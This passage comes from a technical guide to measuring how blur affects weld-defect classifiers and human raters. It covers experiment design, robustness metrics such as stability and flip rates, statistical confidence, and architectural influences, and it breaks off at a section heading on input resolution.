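They also found that several kinds of blur affect people in much the same way. When plotted against Δv, the human curves for box, median, Gaussian, frosted-glass and defocus blur had overlapping confidence intervals, but the curve for motion blur was different. A human limit from a box-filter experiment might therefore apply to an out-of-focus lens at the same Δv, but probably not to the vibration on Renault's line. The participants were recognising whole objects, though, so the result needs to be checked before anyone applies it to pits and cracks.

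### Measuring the limit for welds

A factory could adapt these experiments as follows.

1. Collect photographs of welds whose true state is known from an inspection of the part. Half should be defective, mostly with the smallest defects that matter.
2. Assign each weld at random to one kernel size, and show it to every rater at that size only.
3. Present the photographs in random order, with all kernel sizes mixed together. Use the screen and viewing time that operators have on the line.
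4. Have at least five raters answer OK or KO for every photograph, working separately and without knowing the share of defects.
5. For each kernel size, plot the share of defective welds that the raters call KO and, separately, the share of sound welds that they call OK.
6. Take as the limit the last kernel size before the share of defects found drops below a threshold chosen in advance.

With six kernel sizes and 40 defective and 40 sound welds at each, every rater judges 480 photographs, which takes 40 minutes at five seconds each. The test uses 240 defective welds, nearly half of the about 500 in the whole contest collection.

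The invented results below show why the two curves must be separate. As a pit fades, people see a clean seam and answer OK rather than guessing at random.

| k | Defects found | Sound welds passed | All answers correct, half defective | All answers correct, 2% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% | 97% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 97% | 96% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| 9 | 93% | 97% | 95% | 96.9% |
| 13 | 78% | 98% | 88% | 97.6% |
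| 17 | 41% | 99% | 70% | 97.8% |
| 21 | 12% | 100% | 56% | 98.2% |

If raters must find 90% of the defects, the limit lies between k = 9 and k = 13, so the tester would try k = 11 next. At k = 13, raters miss more than a fifth of the defects, but overall accuracy on the balanced set is still 88%. If a realistic 2% of welds are defective, overall accuracy rises as the blur hides the defects.

How high should the threshold be? The contest's cost table gives a minimum. In the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, a false OK costs 3,000 and an UNKNOWN on a defective weld costs 41. For a sound weld, OK costs 0.4 and UNKNOWN costs 20. If p is the chance that a weld is defective, OK is the cheaper answer only when

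3000p + 0.4(1 − p) < 41p + 20(1 − p),

which means p below about 0.66%. About 2.2% of the contest's welds are defective. If raters pass every weld in which they see no defect, they need to find roughly 70% of the defects to bring the remainder below 0.66%. At any blur where they find fewer, it would be cheaper to send all those welds to the operator. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's requirement that a defective weld never pass as OK calls for a much higher threshold, and 90% is still a compromise.

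The sample size matters too. If raters find the defect in 37 of 40 welds, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. Five raters give 200 answers, but about only 40 defects, and all five will miss an unusually faint pit. The safest course is to require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above the threshold, and to use more welds at the kernel sizes near the limit. Reporting how much the raters differ also helps, since a limit that only the sharpest-eyed rater can reach is not much use.

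In practice, the result is a range of blur levels rather than a single cutoff. Where some raters can see the defect and others can't, a tester could reasonably accept either a correct answer or UNKNOWN.

### Why the raters must not see the sharp photographs

People who have seen a picture clearly keep seeing details that are missing from the blurred version. Brady and Oliva (2012) demonstrated this in *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception* with composite faces, which have one expression in the fine detail and another in the coarse shapes. Viewers see the first expression from close up and the second from far away.

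Eight people judged the faces from fixed distances in random order. In a separate test, they walked away from each face until the two expressions looked equally strong. They stopped about 107 cm further away than their fixed-distance judgements predicted. At that distance, they had favoured the fine detail only 23% of the time in the fixed-distance test. When they started far away and walked forwards, the shift was about 11 cm, too small to distinguish from zero.

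A rater who watches a weld become steadily blurrier will probably report seeing the defect for too long. The method the contest organisers describe, increasing the blur until the weld is no longer visible, has this weakness. Random order alone doesn't remove it, because a rater might still see the sharp version of a weld before the blurred one. Each weld should therefore appear at only one kernel size.

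In *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, Schill, Gray and Brady describe evidence that people see more in a blurred image once they know what it shows, even if they have only been told. Experts are affected too. In the paper's own study, 34 expert radiologists decided whether the abnormality in a mammogram was a mass or a calcification, and Medical Xpress (2023) reports that they did better on degraded mammograms when they had seen the clear versions first.

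For the same reason, an engineer who knows the photographs can't just estimate what other people would see. In *Shared visual attention reduces hindsight bias* (2012), some participants judged whether blurred photographs contained a person. Others, who had seen the photographs unblurred, estimated how many would get it right, and knowing the answer biased their estimates. According to the study, this bias is difficult to correct, so it is better to find raters who haven't seen the photographs than to warn those who have about the bias.

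AI models may not be a reliable substitute for the raters. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) showed sharp photographs to 14 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and told them to answer as a person with poor eyesight. At the strongest level, where people do no better than chance, the models still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly.

Asking models to predict people's accuracy at each level of blur worked better. Estimates from three leading models reproduced 80% to 98% of the real loss of accuracy, but only 42% to 74% for individual photographs. These estimates could help a tester choose kernel sizes for an experiment, but they are too rough to determine whether people can see a particular pit.

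### Do machines see more than people under blur?

A blur limit based on what people can recognise may be too strict. If a classifier can find defects in photographs that are too blurred for people to judge, making it answer UNKNOWN wastes the operator's time.

There is little sign of such an ability for everyday objects. None of the 21 networks that Shen and colleagues compared with people matched human accuracy over the full range of any type of image change, and the gap was largest for blur. Training on sharp pictures is part of the cause. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (Jang and Tong, 2024) found that adding blurred pictures to the training made networks more robust and brought their answers closer to people's. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida, 2023) also found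 that training on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures brought networks closer to human robustness under blur.

Newer models have closed much of the gap with people. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) still found blurred or badly framed photographs of groceries that sighted people recognised but four vision-language models did not fully identify. Chen gave newer models the blurred photographs and compared the models' results with those of four people who had named the same kinds of object at eight levels of blur. In seven of the 14 models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, blur reduced accuracy about as much as it did in people. No model tolerated more blur than people did, even though the people had only 200 milliseconds to view each photograph. An inspector with several seconds to study the picture would presumably do better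 than they did.

Other results hint that models may recognise heavily degraded images better than people do. Under heavy Gaussian noise (Δv above 0.85), the three best networks in Shen and colleagues' study were more accurate than people. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), two frontier models found a target letter among similar ones in images that had lost most of their detail. They succeeded at every level of degradation, even when the letters were smears a few pixels wide. However, no people did the same task, so this result can't show whether the models saw more than a person would.

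In principle, a machine could outperform the eye on the pit too. At k = 24, the pit keeps its full remaining contrast of 3.75 grey levels across a patch of 19 × 19 pixels. If the camera adds random noise of 5 levels to each pixel, averaging over the patch reduces the noise to 5/19, or about 0.26 levels. A computer could then easily detect the pit on perfectly even metal.

However, real welds have ripples, shadows and stains, which averaging doesn't remove. A harmless stain 12 pixels wide and 15 levels darker than the metal also has a peak contrast of 3.75 at k = 24. The two smudges differ slightly in shape, but telling them apart on an uneven surface is much harder than noticing that something is there. Testing is needed to find out whether a network can do it.

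### What would justify a limit beyond the human one

A high score on heavily blurred photographs doesn't prove that a classifier can still recognise the content, because it can answer correctly without using the relevant part of the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an example in which a model answered a question about a picture correctly at every level of blur. In weld inspection, a classifier might answer OK because most welds are OK. It might also have learned that defects were more common with one type of seam or under certain lighting.

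The evidence should therefore include these tests:

- Defective and sound welds that were not in the training data, with labels from the actual part. The classifier has to find the defects without calling large numbers of sound welds KO.
- Pairs of photographs that differ only in the defect. The tester edits the pit out of a sharp photograph and then blurs both versions equally. If the classifier is using the pit, its answer should change from KO to OK.
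- Photographs with real blur from the production camera, because a box filter also removes noise and so leaves faint traces that a real photograph might bury.

The test needs many defective welds. If a classifier misses none of 300, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such defects. A single miss weakens that result. The test would need roughly 300 defective welds for each combination of seam, defect size and blur that the claim covers. The contest has 500 defective welds for all three seams and every purpose, including training.

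Even if a classifier passed, the operator could not confirm a KO from a photograph blurred beyond the human limit and would have to examine the part itself. Nobody would check an OK, and a person who later reviewed the photograph could not spot a mistake. The human limit is the right one to use unless a factory has evidence that its classifier passes and accepts this loss of oversight.

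## Running the sweep and scoring the results

A sweep takes little code. It is harder to decide in advance what the classifier has to achieve, and then to choose scores that show when it falls short.

1. Write down the requirement, including the recognition limit L and the largest permitted fall in each score. For example, the share of defective welds that the classifier calls KO may fall by at most 2 percentage points at any kernel size up to 11.
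2. Choose photographs that the classifier did not see in training, with equal numbers of defective and sound welds and a similar mix of seams in both groups.
3. Run the classifier on the unblurred photographs and save its answers.
4. Blur every original with a box filter of size k, then crop and resize it as the production software does.
5. Run the classifier again, and save the predicted class and all the probabilities.
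6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each kernel size, continuing well past L.
7. Calculate the scores at each kernel size.

In pseudocode, with k = 1 for the unblurred photograph and K for the largest kernel:

```
for each photograph x with true class y:
    for k in 1, 3, 5, ..., K:
        z = resize(crop(box_blur(x, k)))
        answer, probabilities = classifier(z)
        save(id of x, seam, y, k, answer, probabilities)
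```

The tester needs to record both the answer and the probabilities because the answer isn't always the most probable class. For instance, a classifier might answer OK only when the probability of OK is above 99%. Saving all the probabilities lets the tester work out what a different threshold would have done without running the sweep again.

Only a sweep that continues past L can show whether a classifier is over-robust, and it takes little time. Testing 200 photographs at all 51 odd sizes from 1 to 101 requires 10,200 predictions. The contest allows a classifier a twelfth of a second per image, according to its *FAQ*, and at that speed the predictions take about 14 minutes.

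RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, give code for a similar sweep on a program that detects people and vehicles in drone photographs. They use the program's detections on the unaltered image as the reference. They first add haze of strength zero and confirm that the score is exactly 1.0, which is equivalent to checking that stability is 100% at k = 1, and then test 30 strengths of haze. In a second sweep, with water droplets on the lens, the curve is much noisier because the result depends on where the droplets land, so they recommend repeating such tests with different random placements. A box filter has no randomness, so one run is enough.

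### Choosing the test photographs

The contest's *Dataset Description* lists the seam, the resolution and a numerical blur score for every photograph, which makes it easy to match the defective (KO) and sound (OK) groups on these properties. If most of the defective welds came from one seam, a difference between the unmatched groups under blur might be due to the seam.

The blur score also helps identify originals that are already blurred, which a small kernel hardly changes. Because variances add, a photograph with an existing blur of σ = 3 pixels has a total σ of only 3.11 after a box filter with k = 3. A classifier will look very stable on such photographs at small kernel sizes. The tester should either start from sharp originals or report the blurred ones separately.

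Versions of the same photograph can also end up in both the training and test sets. A classifier trained on a blurred copy of a test weld may have memorized that weld, so all versions of a weld should be on the same side of the split. The metadata of the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's larger dataset has a field that links each synthetic image to its source photograph.

### Comparing the result with a permitted maximum

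*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure for tests of this kind developed by Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI in industry. The requirement must set the largest tolerable deviation for a given strength of disturbance. The engineer collects details of the task, data and disturbance, then picks a suitable tool, such as AIMOS. The tool alters the test set and measures the classifier's performance on it, and the engineer compares the result with performance on the unaltered set.

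Suppose the requirement allows accuracy to fall by 5 percentage points at k = 11. The process has three possible outcomes:

- If accuracy falls by 4 points, the classifier meets the requirement.
- If it falls by 6 points, slightly too much, the engineer can reduce the blur until the fall is within 5 points and report that level.
- If it falls by 40 points, the engineer reports the failure and stops, because further testing isn't worthwhile.

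The process doesn't define "slightly". This matters less after a full sweep, because the tester has the results at every level. If D(k) is the fall in the score at kernel size k and d is the largest fall allowed, the tester can report the largest k for which D(j) ≤ d at every tested size j up to and including k. The smaller sizes must also pass because a box filter can reverse fine stripes, so a classifier might fail at k = 9 and pass again at k = 11.

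Awadid and Robert also suggest continuing down to almost no disturbance, whatever the threshold, to learn more about the classifier's range. That still leaves out blur stronger than the requirement, which is needed to detect an over-robust classifier. They report that the programme tried the process on weld inspection and other industrial tasks, but the results are confidential.

### The scores

For n photographs, let y_i be the true class of photograph i, a_i(k) the classifier's answer at kernel size k, and p_i(k) its confidence in that answer. The notation 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

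| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Stability | S(k) = (1/n) · Σ 1[a_i(k) = a_i(1)] |
| Accuracy | A(k) = (1/n) · Σ 1[a_i(k) = y_i] |
| Recall for class c | R_c(k) = (photographs with y_i = c and a_i(k) = c) / (photographs with y_i = c) |
| Balanced accuracy | (R_OK(k) + R_KO(k)) / 2 |
| KO-to-OK flip rate | (photographs with a_i(1) = KO and a_i(k) = OK) / (photographs with a_i(1) = KO) |
| OK-to-KO flip rate | (photographs with a_i(1) = OK and a_i(k) = KO) / (photographs with a_i(1) = OK) |
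| Mean confidence | C(k) = (1/n) · Σ p_i(k) |

Recall for KO is the share of defective welds that the classifier classifies as KO. Stability, flip rates and mean confidence can be computed without labels.

Flip rates distinguish between changes that stability counts alike. Suppose two classifiers each change their answer on 20 of 200 welds, giving both a stability of 90%. The first changes 20 sound welds from OK to KO, so the operator has 20 more photographs to look at. The second changes 20 defective welds from KO to OK, so 20 defective welds leave the factory. A change from KO to UNKNOWN also lowers stability, but it is harmless because the operator still sees the weld. When labels are available, the tester should calculate the KO-to-OK rate for the truly defective welds alone, where every such flip creates a new false OK.

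Classifiers can also rank in opposite orders on accuracy and stability. Shen and colleagues found that, of two strong networks tested under Gaussian noise, one was more accurate over the whole range of noise, but the other kept its original predictions more often.

Mean confidence is most informative when calculated separately for right and wrong answers. If wrong answers become more common as k grows but the classifier's confidence in them doesn't fall, the tester can't use confidence to filter them out.

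### The area under a curve, and where to split it

To compare classifiers by a single number, testers often use the area under a curve. For a sweep with kernel sizes k_1 to k_m, the area under the stability curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

Area = Σ (k_(j+1) − k_j) · (S(k_j) + S(k_(j+1)))/2 ÷ (k_m − k_1),

where j runs from 1 to m − 1. The same formula works for accuracy or recall.

The interval widths, k_(j+1) − k_j, matter when the sizes are unevenly spaced. If the tester adds extra sizes where the curve is steep, a plain average of all the points gives that region too much weight. Shen and colleagues found a similar distortion in ImageNet-C. For Gaussian noise, that benchmark has almost no images in the milder half of the visible range, and one network scored higher on it than another that was more accurate over the full range.

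Shen and colleagues estimate the area by fitting a smooth curve that can never rise. This reduces random scatter, but it would also erase a real rise, which a box filter can cause by reversing a pattern. A tester who fits such a curve should also plot the original points.

A more serious problem with a single area is that high stability is good up to the recognition limit and bad beyond it. Consider two invented classifiers, with L = 11:

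| k | 1 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 21 | Area, 1 to 11 | Area, 11 to 21 | Whole area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100% | 98% | 94% | 40% | 10% | 97.2% | 41.8% | 69.5% |
| Classifier B | 100% | 69% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 74.0% | 65.0% | 69.5% |

The total areas are identical, but nearly all of A's answers stay the same while people can still judge the weld, and most change once they can't. B changes almost a third of its answers under mild blur, and the rest stay the same even in photographs that nobody can judge. Splitting the area at L shows this difference clearly.

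The area beyond L needs a second score. A's stability might have fallen there because A switched to UNKNOWN, as it should, or because it switched from KO to OK, which would be disastrous. The tester should therefore plot the share of photographs beyond L that the classifier calls UNKNOWN and, separately, the share of defective welds that it calls OK. A classifier without an UNKNOWN output can't respond correctly beyond L, however stable it is.

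Shen and colleagues split their areas in a related way, by comparing a network's curve with the human one. Let A_h be the area under the human curve and A_m the area under the model's. They measure the area by which people lead the model, A_(h>m), and the area by which the model leads people, A_(m>h), and calculate two indices:

- Human-relative index = 1 − A_(h>m)/A_h. It equals 1 if the model is at least as good as people everywhere.
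- Superiority index = A_(m>h)/A_m. It equals 0 if the model never does better than people.

Two sizes of the same network design show why both measures are useful. Under uniform noise, the larger network was closer to human accuracy until about 80% of the visible information was gone. Beyond that point, its accuracy dropped well below the smaller network's, so the smaller network had the higher superiority index.

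The indices count any lead over people as an advantage. This is reasonable for accuracy, because the model gets more answers right, but a lead in stability may only mean that the model repeats its first answer when the image is too blurred to show anything useful. In a weld test, a high superiority index for stability beyond L is a reason to look for false OKs.

### A classifier that always answers OK

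A program that answers OK to every photograph is a good test of the scores themselves. On 1,000 welds in the proportions of the Foundation's dataset, 986 OK and 14 KO, its results are the same at every level of blur:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Stability | 100% |
| Accuracy | 98.6% |
| Recall for OK | 100% |
| Recall for KO | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% |
| F1, with OK as the positive class | 0.993 |
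| F1, with KO as the positive class | 0 |

F1 combines precision and recall for one class, which testers call the positive class. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct. With TP for correct positive answers, FP for false alarms and FN for missed positives,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

If OK is the positive class, the program has 986 true positives and 14 false positives, so F1 = 1972/1986 ≈ 0.993. If KO is the positive class, it has no true positives and 14 false negatives, so F1 = 0. An F1 score for weld inspection therefore means little unless the reader knows which class is positive. Averaging the two values gives 0.496, which better reflects the program's poor performance.

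The flip rates don't reveal the problem with this program either. It never answers KO, so its KO-to-OK flip rate is undefined (0 divided by 0). Only recall for KO, or a score that includes it, shows that the program is useless.

On a test set with equal numbers of each class, accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy and the program scores 50%. This is the main reason for balancing the set, but it also makes precision look far better than it would be in the factory. A classifier that finds 90% of defects and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound welds has a KO precision of 95% on a balanced set. If 2.2% of welds are defective, as in the contest, its precision is 29%, so most KO answers are false alarms. Recall doesn't depend on the mix of classes, so the tester can measure it on the balanced set and then calculate precision for the real mix.

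### The Renault challenge's blur score

The contest's robustness score uses an area of this kind. According to the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, the organisers calculate the area under the performance curve on a "weld-balanced" subset of their test photographs. They measure the area only up to the visual limit, so stability beyond it does not raise the score. Blur and luminosity each count for 30% of the robustness score, and rotation and translation for 20% each. Robustness counts for 25% of the final result, so blur accounts for about 7.5% before the scores are rescaled.

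Performance was originally measured by precision, which is a poor choice for this curve. With KO as the positive class, a classifier that finds one of 14 defects and raises no false alarms has a precision of 100% but an F1 of 0.13. A classifier could therefore keep perfect precision as blur increases by labeling only the most obvious defects KO.

On June 13, 2025, after a warm-up round, the organisers replaced precision with F1 as the main measure of performance and robustness. This solves the problem only if KO is the positive class. If OK is the positive class, the change would have raised the always-OK program's score on the 1,000 welds above from 98.6% to 99.3%. The positive class is labelled "1" in the published precision formula, with no indication of whether that means OK or KO.

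F1 also doesn't treat UNKNOWN as a separate outcome. With KO as the positive class, a defective weld that the classifier sends to the operator counts as a miss, just like one it labels OK. The blur curve therefore hides a difference that the contest's cost table includes.

The organisers checked their ranking by using it to score imaginary classifiers. A perfect one scored 100, and one with classification errors of 2.5% to 5% scored about 90. "Full UNKNOWN", which never gives a verdict, scored about 10. "Full OK", "Full KO" and random answers all scored very low. Any factory can run the same check with a few lines of code, and should do so before scoring a real classifier.

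These final scores combine all parts of the contest, so they don't show how the blur score alone would rate "Full OK". The imaginary classifiers also have only an overall error rate. An error rate of 1% would mean misclassifying about 229 of the contest's photographs, which could include nearly half of its 500 defective welds. It would be useful to add an imaginary classifier whose very few errors are all false OKs that appear as the blur increases.

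### How much a small number of defects can prove

Suppose a classifier finds all 14 defective welds in a test set and none of its answers flips at k = 11. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n welds is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Defective welds tested, with no flips | Flip rate could still be as high as |
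|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

A classifier could lose almost one defect in five and still get a perfect result on 14 defective welds. A single flip among the 14 raises the upper limit on the flip rate to about 30%. The contest's standard test set is 20% of the photographs and has about 100 defective welds. If those were split equally among the three seams, each seam would have about 33, and a perfect result on one seam would still allow a flip rate of nearly 9%.

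Testing more kernel sizes doesn't make up for having few welds. Running 14 welds at 20 levels of blur gives 280 predictions, but they all come from the same 14 welds, and the classifier may handle all of those welds well for the same reason. A smooth KO recall curve can look more precise than it is, so each point should have a confidence interval.

Hu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, allowing repeats in their random batches and measuring how much the score varies from batch to batch. In their example, ResNet50's accuracy on 200 batches of 50 photographs fell by 0.45 percentage points under Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. The upper end of the 95% interval was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.45 points. The network failed because the requirement allowed no fall in accuracy.

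That rule is very strict because the whole interval has to be at or below zero. A classifier whose true accuracy did not change would pass at most about one time in 20. The Confiance.ai rule allows some deviation but makes no allowance for chance in the measured values. A sensible way to combine the two is to require the upper end of the interval to stay below the permitted maximum.

The bootstrap also fails when there are no flips. Every batch drawn from 14 unflipped welds contains no flips, so the estimated uncertainty is zero, and the tester should use the formula above instead. It is also better to sample the defective welds separately, because a batch of 50 drawn from all the photographs would contain only about one defective weld at the contest's proportions.

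When comparing two classifiers, the tester should run both on the same welds and look at the welds where their results differ. Suppose classifier A flips on 5 of 100 defective welds and B flips on 12, including 3 that both flip on. Then A alone flips on 2 and B alone on 9. If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 6.5% of the time, so the test is weak evidence that A is better, even though B has more than twice as many flips.

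### Blur combined with other changes

A photograph from the line may be blurred, dark and slightly rotated at once. Testing every combination quickly comes to require a lot of computation. Three kinds of change with six levels each, including "none", give 6³ = 216 combinations. Of these, one has no change, 15 have a single change, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, propose running only the 91 combinations with at most two changes and estimating the rest. If the changes acted independently, a classifier that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate changes would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. Because changes often interact, the tool trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the results of the 91 tests instead of multiplying accuracies. The forest predicts whether the classifier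 will be right at given levels of each change.

Arif and colleagues compared the estimates with full tests on five tasks, four with images and one with text. They report an error of less than 7% for scores averaged over many combinations, with 60% to 80% fewer classifier predictions. Part of the reduction comes from testing images in batches of 100 and stopping once the score has changed by less than 0.5 percentage points over the last few batches.

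The estimates were less reliable for the two tasks that included blur, reading handwritten digits and recognising traffic signs. Arif and colleagues attribute the larger errors to combined effects that become harder to predict as the changes get stronger, but they did not test whether blur itself was responsible. The forest was not trained on any combination with all three changes at level 3 or above, and its largest error on those combinations was 10.9 percentage points on any task.

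For welds, the four changes in the contest (blur, luminosity, rotation and translation) would give 1,296 combinations at six levels each, of which only 171 have two changes or fewer. The saving would be large, but an error of several percentage points is far too big for deciding whether a classifier misses 1% of defects. The method is better suited to finding the combinations that look worst, which the tester can then run in full. It should also use only defective welds, because the tool scores overall accuracy and 100 ordinary weld photographs contain about two defects. The score could therefore settle long before the test had covered enough defects.

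Combining changes also moves the recognition limit. A pit that people can see at k = 11 in good light may be invisible at k = 11 in a dark photograph, even if the darkness alone would not hide it. Arif and colleagues suggest excluding unrealistic combinations with an automatic measure of image quality, but they found pairs of pictures with equal quality scores, only one of which was recognisable. The limit for blurred, dark welds therefore has to be measured in a separate experiment with people.

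## Why stability curves differ between architectures

Classifiers built for the same task can have very different stability curves. One possible reason is the architecture (the type, size and order of the operations in the network). Another is training, which sets the weights those operations use. The software that prepares the images also has an effect. Finished classifiers usually differ in all three, so you can't tell from a ranking alone which one causes the difference.

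### The AIMOS ranking at Renault

The AIMOS test of Renault's weld classifiers produced a ranking of this kind. According to CEA-List, an automated step generated photographs with different focus and exposure, and AIMOS then checked how far each model's results stayed accurate within the set limits. In its account, CEA-List doesn't name the architectures or kernel sizes, or mention any over-robust models.

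AIMOS can rank models but not explain the ranking, because it uses only their outputs. Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe how the tool transforms the inputs, works out the required outputs and compares them with the model's. *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods* (Chihani, 2023) adds that this works for any type of model, including some that are not neural networks.

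Networks with the same architecture can differ in stability, so a gap in stability need not come from the architecture. In a second AIMOS test, CEA-List ran the tool on 45 small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. All 45 have the same arrangement of layers but cover different flight situations. If another aircraft approaches from the mirrored angle, the network should recommend the mirrored turn. Under this rule, 42 networks were more than 95% stable, while the other three were only 60% to 70% stable.

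The type of blur could also affect the Renault ranking. Awadid and Robert list Gaussian, horizontal and vertical motion, and defocus blur among the tool's options, but no box filter. The same classifiers might rank differently in a box-filter sweep.

### What the shape of a curve can show

An early drop means many answers depended on detail that a small blur removes. Whether this is a fault depends on the recognition limit. If the smallest important pits disappear at k = 9, a classifier that switches many answers to UNKNOWN at k = 11 is behaving correctly.

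A gradual decline is harder to interpret because it can occur even when every answer changes abruptly. Suppose that each photograph's answer changes once, at its failure point, and never changes back. Stability at k is then the share of photographs whose failure point is above k. If the failure points are spread evenly between k = 3 and k = 41, the curve falls in a nearly straight line. To find out whether the classifier becomes less certain before it changes its answer, the tester has to plot the classifier's probabilities for individual photographs.

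A plateau at high blur often means that the classifier gives almost every picture the same class. Stability then settles at the share of sharp photographs that the classifier had assigned to that class, so the height of the plateau reflects the mix of photographs rather than the quality of the classifier. For a classifier that labels all heavily blurred welds OK, the plateau would be at about 50% on a balanced test set and 98.6% on the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's dataset.

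Networks seem more prone to such collapses than people. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared the errors of people and networks on pictures from 16 categories, distorted in 12 ways. For each pair of classes, they measured whether one was mistaken for the other more often than the reverse. People's errors were lopsided in 71% of the pairs, with an average difference of 0.04. The networks' errors were lopsided in only 54%, but with an average difference of 0.14, because they concentrated in a few dominant classes. These figures combine all the distortions, so they suggest a reason for plateaus under blur but don't prove it.

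Stability can even recover as the blur increases, which looks like good news and may be the opposite. In this invented example, a classifier is right about all of 1,000 sharp photographs, 22 of which show defective welds, as in the contest's collection:

| k | Sound welds called KO | Defective welds called OK | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 11 | 150 | 4 | 84.6% |
| 21 | 60 | 15 | 92.5% |
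| 41 | 0 | 22 | 97.8% |

Moderate blur causes false alarms, and heavy blur makes every seam look clean. Stability rises from 84.6% to 97.8% while the classifier goes from missing four defects to missing all of them.

A recovery in the stability curve can also occur because the box filter swaps the light and dark bands of fine stripes. If the recovery disappears with a Gaussian blur of the same width, the box filter caused it. Otherwise, the tester should look at the predictions for each class.

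### Fine texture and coarse shape

Blur removes surface texture before it removes an object's outline. A classifier that recognises zebras by their stripes should therefore fail sooner than one that relies on their shape. Caglar and colleagues mention a related error, in which a network mistakes zebras for barcodes but not the reverse.

A tester can check whether a classifier relies on fine detail by subtracting the blurred photograph from the original and adding a uniform grey. The result contains only the detail that the blur removed. If the classifier is right on these images but wrong on the blurred ones, it relies on fine detail. If it fails on both, the result is hard to interpret, because the subtracted images look unlike anything in the training data.

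Reliance on fine detail can be useful in weld inspection because pits and cracks are fine detail. A classifier that judged only the outline of the seam would be very stable but nearly useless. High stability is therefore valuable only if the classifier also has high recall for small defects on sharp photographs.

### First-layer filters and downsampling

Much of the recent evidence about individual design choices concerns noise. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained networks on ImageNet photographs before and after adding Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount. They found four features that went with better resistance to noise:

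- larger filters in the first layer
- smaller input images
- average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their average, instead of max pooling, which keeps only the largest
- ordinary training on labelled pictures, instead of CLIP, a method that trains a network to match pictures with captions

These results may not apply to blur. Averaging cancels out the random detail that noise adds, but it can't restore the real detail that blur removes. Training results also suggest that the two differ. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that extra training on either blurred or noisy pictures improved accuracy on new pictures with the same kind of damage, but not on pictures with the other kind.

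The evidence for larger first-layer filters is also weaker than it looks, even for noise. Kim and colleagues measured how far each of 1,174 networks moved in the ranking when they added noise. One network that processes images in 32-pixel squares rose 506 places, while its counterpart with 16-pixel squares rose 375. But the two lost almost the same amount of accuracy. The first fell 16.5 percentage points, from 74.90% to 58.44%, and the second fell 16.9 points, from 79.15% to 62.21%. The network with the smaller squares remained more accurate on noisy images.

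Larger first-layer filters may also make a network more stable under blur, because the variances of the filter and the blur add. A box blur with k = 5 doubles the σ of a filter that averages over 3 pixels, from 0.82 to 1.63, but raises the σ of a 7-pixel average by only 22%, from 2.00 to 2.45. The wider filter's output should therefore change less. But trained filters are rarely plain averages, and a large one can still respond to fine stripes, so this needs testing on real networks.

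*Graded convolutional networks* (2026) uses the same rule in a network that measures an image at a range of scales. In part of this design, the measurements of a blurred image are exactly those of the sharp image at a coarser scale. The experiments compared the network with a twin that differed only in one normalisation step, which rescales values inside the network. On digit images with a Gaussian blur of σ = 2, the network lost 7.6 percentage points of accuracy and the twin lost 30.6. On half-size digits with a blur of σ = 1, the network scored 86.3% and the twin scored 62.6%.

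This is strong evidence that a single design choice can change sensitivity to blur, since everything else was the same and the result held in all three training splits. However, the less sensitive model was also less accurate than its twin on sharp digits in all three. Digits are also much simpler than welds, so the result may not carry over to them.

Downsampling, the step that reduces the size of an image or of the values inside a network, is another plausible cause. If a network keeps every second value and drops the rest, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. Anti-aliased downsampling smooths the values first. The row of pixels 0, 90, 0, 90, which a box filter with k = 3 turns into 60, 30, 60, 30, shows how this interacts with blur. Three ways of halving the row give these values:

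| Downsampling method | Sharp | After blur, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first value of each pair | 0 | 60 |
| Keep the larger value of each pair | 90 | 60 |
| Average each pair | 45 | 45 |

Averaging removes the stripes whether or not the image is blurred. With the other two methods, a mild blur changes the brightness of a whole area. A network that averages should therefore have a flatter stability curve for small blur kernels, at least on surfaces with regular ripples.

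Kim and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with different pooling in the first stage and found that the benefit of average pooling over max pooling under noise varied widely between tasks. Average pooling raised accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1% on noisy pictures of aircraft, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on noisy pictures of birds. The benefit under blur could vary as much between tasks.

### Input resolution

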